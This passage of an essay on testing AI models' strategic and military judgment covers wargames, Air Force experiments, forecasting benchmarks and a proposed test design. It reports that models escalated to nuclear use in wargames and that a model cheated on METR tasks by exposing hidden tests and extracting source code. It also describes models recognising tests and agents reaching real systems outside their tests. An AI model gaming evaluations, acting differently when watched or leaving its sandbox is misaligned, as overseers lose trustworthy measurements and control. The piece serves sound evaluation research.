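Payne's models did face the consequences of their choices, but the rules influenced what they chose. Each picked from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Payne suggests that training may make it harder for models to give in than to escalate. The game's design could explain some of this more simply. Its prompts included warnings to some players that their opportunity might not come again, and a description of one side's leader as unpredictable. A player could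 also win by launching a nuclear strike on the last turn, which no sane government would count as success. Testers who want to measure strategic competence should first write down each side's goals and what it is unwilling to sacrifice for them, and have the umpires score against that.

Payne kept better records than Millennium Challenge did. The program had a small chance of replacing a player's action with a more violent one, to imitate accidents and unauthorized launches. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war this way, after choosing actions rated 725 and 950 on a scale where full war is 1,000. Because the log recorded the choice and the result separately, a reader can see that both choices were extreme but neither was for full war.

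In real free play, a model could type any order, and someone would have to decide what happened. The company that built the model should not supply the umpires, just as Joint Forces Command should not have judged its own concept. Two umpires could rule separately on each important move, and the tester could report how often they disagreed. Other AI models could act as umpires cheaply, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes using traditional wargame adjudication to improve tests in which AI does the judging. An AI umpire might favor well-written orders, so a clerk should first reduce every order to the unit, the place, the action and the time.

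### The same tasks for people and machines

The US Air Force tried part of the assessment-center method in 2025 in three Las Vegas experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the first, software developers spent two weeks building AI tools that made a battle staff's decisions seven times faster, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

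The second experiment compared software with people more directly. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the software gave recommendations in under 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams working without it. According to the U.S. Department of War, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with about the same accuracy as people. In one case, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* draws attention to hallucinations, which are outputs that the software has made up.

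The third experiment required whole plans, such as a bomber's route with its refueling, reconnaissance and protection from air defenses. Seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators. Henley's Air Force news release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports initial results. The best software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of its plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with about 19 minutes and 48 percent for people.

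These figures compare the best tool with typical people. If all seven tools produced valid plans 85 percent of the time and judges looked at 30 plans from each, the top score would still average about 93 percent through luck. This effect is much too small to explain a gap of 49 points, but it is a reason to distrust the 97 percent figure. The release also omits the number of plans and whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

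DASH also counted plans as valid without any enemy reacting to them, and staff inserted the weather by hand. It is therefore good evidence that software can produce workable plans quickly, but weak evidence of strategic competence. Later experiments kept to the same themes, with *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) again reporting faster decisions. According to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, the Air Force now owns the software that lets competing companies' tools run in one test environment, so it could give them all the same problems.

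In early 2026, three faculty panels at the US Army War College gave four commercial models (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok) the oral examination that the college's senior officers take at the end of their studies. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that all four passed, although they had not received the core course materials. The live questioning also revealed differences between the models that standard AI tests had missed. A panel can follow up on a weak answer, much as an opponent would attack a weak point, although the panel isn't trying to win.

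Small Wars Journal (2026) treats the models' results on MilBench, a test of military knowledge, as a floor. It argues that the models have shown command of frameworks, vocabulary and history but not judgment under uncertainty. An article in Military Strategy Magazine reports that experiments with staff officers at the same War College found language models unreliable at calculation, geography and long-term memory. Newer models may have overcome some of these weaknesses. But a model, like a manager in an assessment center, can do well in conversation and badly at another task, so passing one examination is not enough to show strategic competence.

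Business researchers have tried two more of the usual exercises with AI, a case discussion and a business simulation. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes an experiment by INSEAD and Wharton in which a human board and a simulated board of AI models discussed the same business case. The simulation, run in 2024, was of a car company. Cambridge Judge Business School says it had 344 participants and drew on real data about prices, sales and the disruption caused by COVID-19. According to The Lowdown's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), players had to raise the company's market value and avoid being fired by a virtual board. Vlamis wrote for Business Insider that OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than people on most measures, but the virtual board fired it sooner because it handled sudden shocks badly.

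The researchers compared GPT-4o with only four of the participants, the two best students and two executives. Luck probably raised the best students' scores, which made them harder to beat. But two executives are far too few to represent executives in general, and a few shocks are too few to show much about how a model handles shocks. The experiment's scoring rule is more useful. It ends the game when the board loses patience, which revealed the failure that an average would have hidden.

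Blind rating, which the Army did with a curtain at Fort Knox, is harder with AI systems because models write in a recognizable way. Human candidates could type their answers into the same form as the model, and someone could delay the model's replies. Raters would then guess which candidates were human. If they guess right far more than half the time, their ratings may partly reflect what they think of AI.

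### Forecasts as a track record

A new AI model has no past postings to assess, but testers can build a record for it by asking it hundreds of questions about the future and scoring the answers. AI systems placed first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal online forecasting contest, in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a Texan built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It also notes that the contest covers only four months and that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms, compares such wins to exhibition matches.

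Until recently, stricter comparisons favored people. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses, covers four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025 in which a team of top forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answered the same questions. The people won every quarter, and in three of the four the margin was too large to attribute to chance. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the most accurate people in earlier tournaments. For the best system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed 41 percent of the time. This result does not show that they are equally accurate.

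The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute adjusts statistically for the later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, which the 2024 group mostly did not. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the point is sound. *Not So Fast* adds that an older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been shown. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the prices they were given. If people and models both stay close to the market price, their scores will be similar even if one has better judgment.

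A test can avoid some of these problems by using events that no market covers. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models to compare pairs of new American technology companies and predict which would raise more money, while the companies were still raising it. The best model's ranking of the 30 companies had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual results, compared with 0.04 to 0.45 for the human evaluators, who were 346 managers and three investors. The models made 870 comparisons, but these involved only 30 independent companies, so the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 0.87. The experiment is still strong evidence that the best model was better than most of the people at this task.

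Unlike predicting who will raise money, deciding what to do requires conditional forecasts, such as whether the enemy will go around a mountain pass if a commander mines it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Better models may have narrowed the gap, but nobody has yet shown that their success on ordinary questions carries over to conditional ones.

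### What a rerun is worth

An army would need 194 battles to show reliably that a commander wins 60 percent of the time. A tester could run an AI model through 200 in an afternoon at little cost. But if those are 10 scenarios run 20 times each, they provide less evidence than 200 different battles would, because a scenario that suits the model will suit it every time.

The usual correction treats the runs as a smaller number of independent ones. With *n* runs in total, *m* runs per scenario and a correlation ρ between runs of the same scenario, the effective number is

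*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If 200 runs are spread evenly over 10 scenarios, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.2, the effective number of runs is 200/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 42. If the model wins 60 percent of the 200 runs, a tester who treats them as independent will put its true win rate between 53 and 67 percent. With 42 effective runs, the range is 45 to 75 percent, which includes the win rate of an ordinary player.

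More scenarios help much more than more reruns.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 42 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 111 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

With 10 scenarios and a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same scenario, the effective number of independent results cannot exceed 10/0.2, or 50. At the same correlation, 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in the second DASH experiment would count as at most 100 independent ones. The real correlation could be higher or lower, and testers can estimate it by comparing how much results vary within scenarios with how much they vary between scenarios.

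Reruns help to separate skill from circumstances. A tester can swap two models' armies and replay the same battle from the same turn, which nobody can do with two colonels in a war. The equivalent of a commander's staff is the scaffolding, the software around a model that searches for information and combines several answers. In a Metaculus tournament in fall 2025, the best scaffolding improved results by about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Testers can run each model with each set of scaffolding to find out which of the two is responsible for the results. They can also avoid the range restriction that affects Perisher, because the exercises are simulated and a model that fails the entry test can safely take the rest of the course.

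### Models that know the answer, or know they are being tested

Asking an officer how an obscure historical campaign ended could test their foresight, but a language model has probably read about the campaign, and telling it to ignore what it knows does not work. The Metaculus review cites a study in which models pretending not to know the outcomes scored 52 percent differently from models that did not know them. Startups that develop AI forecasters test them on past questions using only information available at the time, but the model's training must have ended before the event. Fictional scenarios are safer, though a model may still recognize a famous battle under new names.

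Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, as officers did at the National Training Center when they believed their careers depended on it. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, noticed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned substantially about the test environment during an evaluation in June 2026. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) raises the same concern about judgments of war. (Alignment means how well a model's behavior fits what people intend.) Testers can hide some test tasks among ordinary work and check whether the model acts the same in both. If it does not, its test scores measure only how it behaves in tests.

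A score is also valid only for a limited time. Payne's paper on GPT-5.2 appeared in February 2026, and by June METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. The opposing force in the desert also changes, but it takes months to reorganize, while a company can replace a model overnight for every user. Even an unchanged model's score does not stay valid, because the model's knowledge goes out of date. A test report should therefore name the exact version, its instructions and its scaffolding, and testers should repeat a fixed set of scenarios whenever any of these changes.

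### Three scores for one model

METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on METR's software tasks. In one case, it included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

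| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

For example, suppose a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 60 percent if the tester drops the five tasks it cheated on, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. Dropping those tasks also leaves only five, which is why that method's interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

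Free play makes the line between strategy and cheating harder to draw, because controllers are supposed to reward surprises. In Millennium Challenge, Van Riper's use of couriers was a legitimate surprise, but the missile hits he gained through a flaw in the simulation were not. Tests of AI could use the same distinction, allowing tricks that deceive the opponent but treating any that deceive the umpires or alter the scoring program as cheating. The tester has to set this rule before the first game and should publish the results with and without the disputed moves. METR warns that future models with fewer visible faults may have learned to avoid detection, so a later model that is never caught cheating is not necessarily more honest.

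The rulebook also needs a boundary that the software cannot cross. More than once in 2026, AI agents reached real computer systems outside the tests they were taking part in. Fences and range officers help keep a brigade inside its training area, but an agent with an internet connection may face no similar barrier. The test network should have no route to the outside, and one person should have the authority to stop the game at any time.

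### A test built from these practices

The following design would test whether a model can plan for one side of a crisis against an enemy who adapts.

1. Retired officers and diplomats write 40 fictional crises after the model's training has ended. They give each side written goals and limits and keep everything off the internet.
2. A standing red team of eight people plays the enemy. They have qualified by examination and practice games, and they may read records of the model's earlier games.
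3. The blue side is either the model or one of ten human teams, each of which plays four games. Both use the same information and time limits, and both send their orders through a clerk, who puts them into a standard form.
4. The red team splits into two crews. Each crew plays every crisis once, against the model in half of them and against people in the other half. This makes 80 games, or 40 for each crew, which at one game a day takes eight weeks.
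5. Before each main move, blue gives probabilities for events that an umpire has chosen, such as whether red will close the strait by the next turn. Each game has 20 such questions.
6. Two umpires rule separately on disputed moves and then confer. They record every result before restoring anyone's losses.
7. Raters who don't know who played blue, or who won, score blue's decisions at three points in each game.
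8. The tester then restarts the model ten times from the most important turn of each game, to see whether it makes the same choice again.

The final report would give the win rate, the forecasting score, the raters' scores, and the results under each of three ways of counting cheating. It would not combine them into a single grade, because which side looked better would then depend on the weights, as it did for Priya and Tom.

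The most obvious objection is that 40 games a side is still too few. Testers could reliably tell an 80 percent win rate from a 50 percent one, but they would usually miss a difference between 60 and 50. Each side also makes 800 forecasts, which are worth about 167 independent ones if forecasts in the same game correlate at 0.2. That is enough to show a moderate difference in how well the model and the human teams read the enemy, which is only one of the skills needed to win.

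Another objection is that typing orders into a form is not command. Nobody on either side goes three weeks with little sleep, as Perisher's candidates do, and every order reaches a unit that obeys it. Leaving out fatigue probably favors the people, who would tire in a long war when the model would not. The model probably benefits from the guaranteed obedience, since it never has to persuade a reluctant brigade commander. A few games with staff officers who misunderstand or resist orders would show how much that benefit matters.

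The red team might also play differently against a machine, perhaps more boldly because a machine cannot embarrass its members. Delaying the model's replies and standardizing its orders would partly disguise it, but an experienced team would probably recognize it after a few weeks. The organizers could ask the team to guess after each game whether it had played a person or a model. If the guesses were usually right, the organizers couldn't tell whether the model's results came from its skill or from the way people treated it.

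Nobody knows whether a good test result would predict good decisions in real use. This is also true of most tests of human commanders, but it is easier to check with a model. During real staff exercises, the model could record recommendations that nobody acts on, and assessors could later compare them with what the staff did and what happened. Including models that failed the test would help show whether they also give worse recommendations. Only wartime evidence could show whether the test predicts good decisions in war, but assessors could also check it against peacetime decisions about logistics or negotiations, which come up every month.

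The most serious objection is that the test could create the ability it measures. Its records would be excellent material for training a model to get better at defeating people, and the company that owned the model would have an obvious reason to ask for them. The organizers could refuse to release the records and let outside researchers examine them only on site. This would also protect the scenarios, but make the results harder for everyone else to check.
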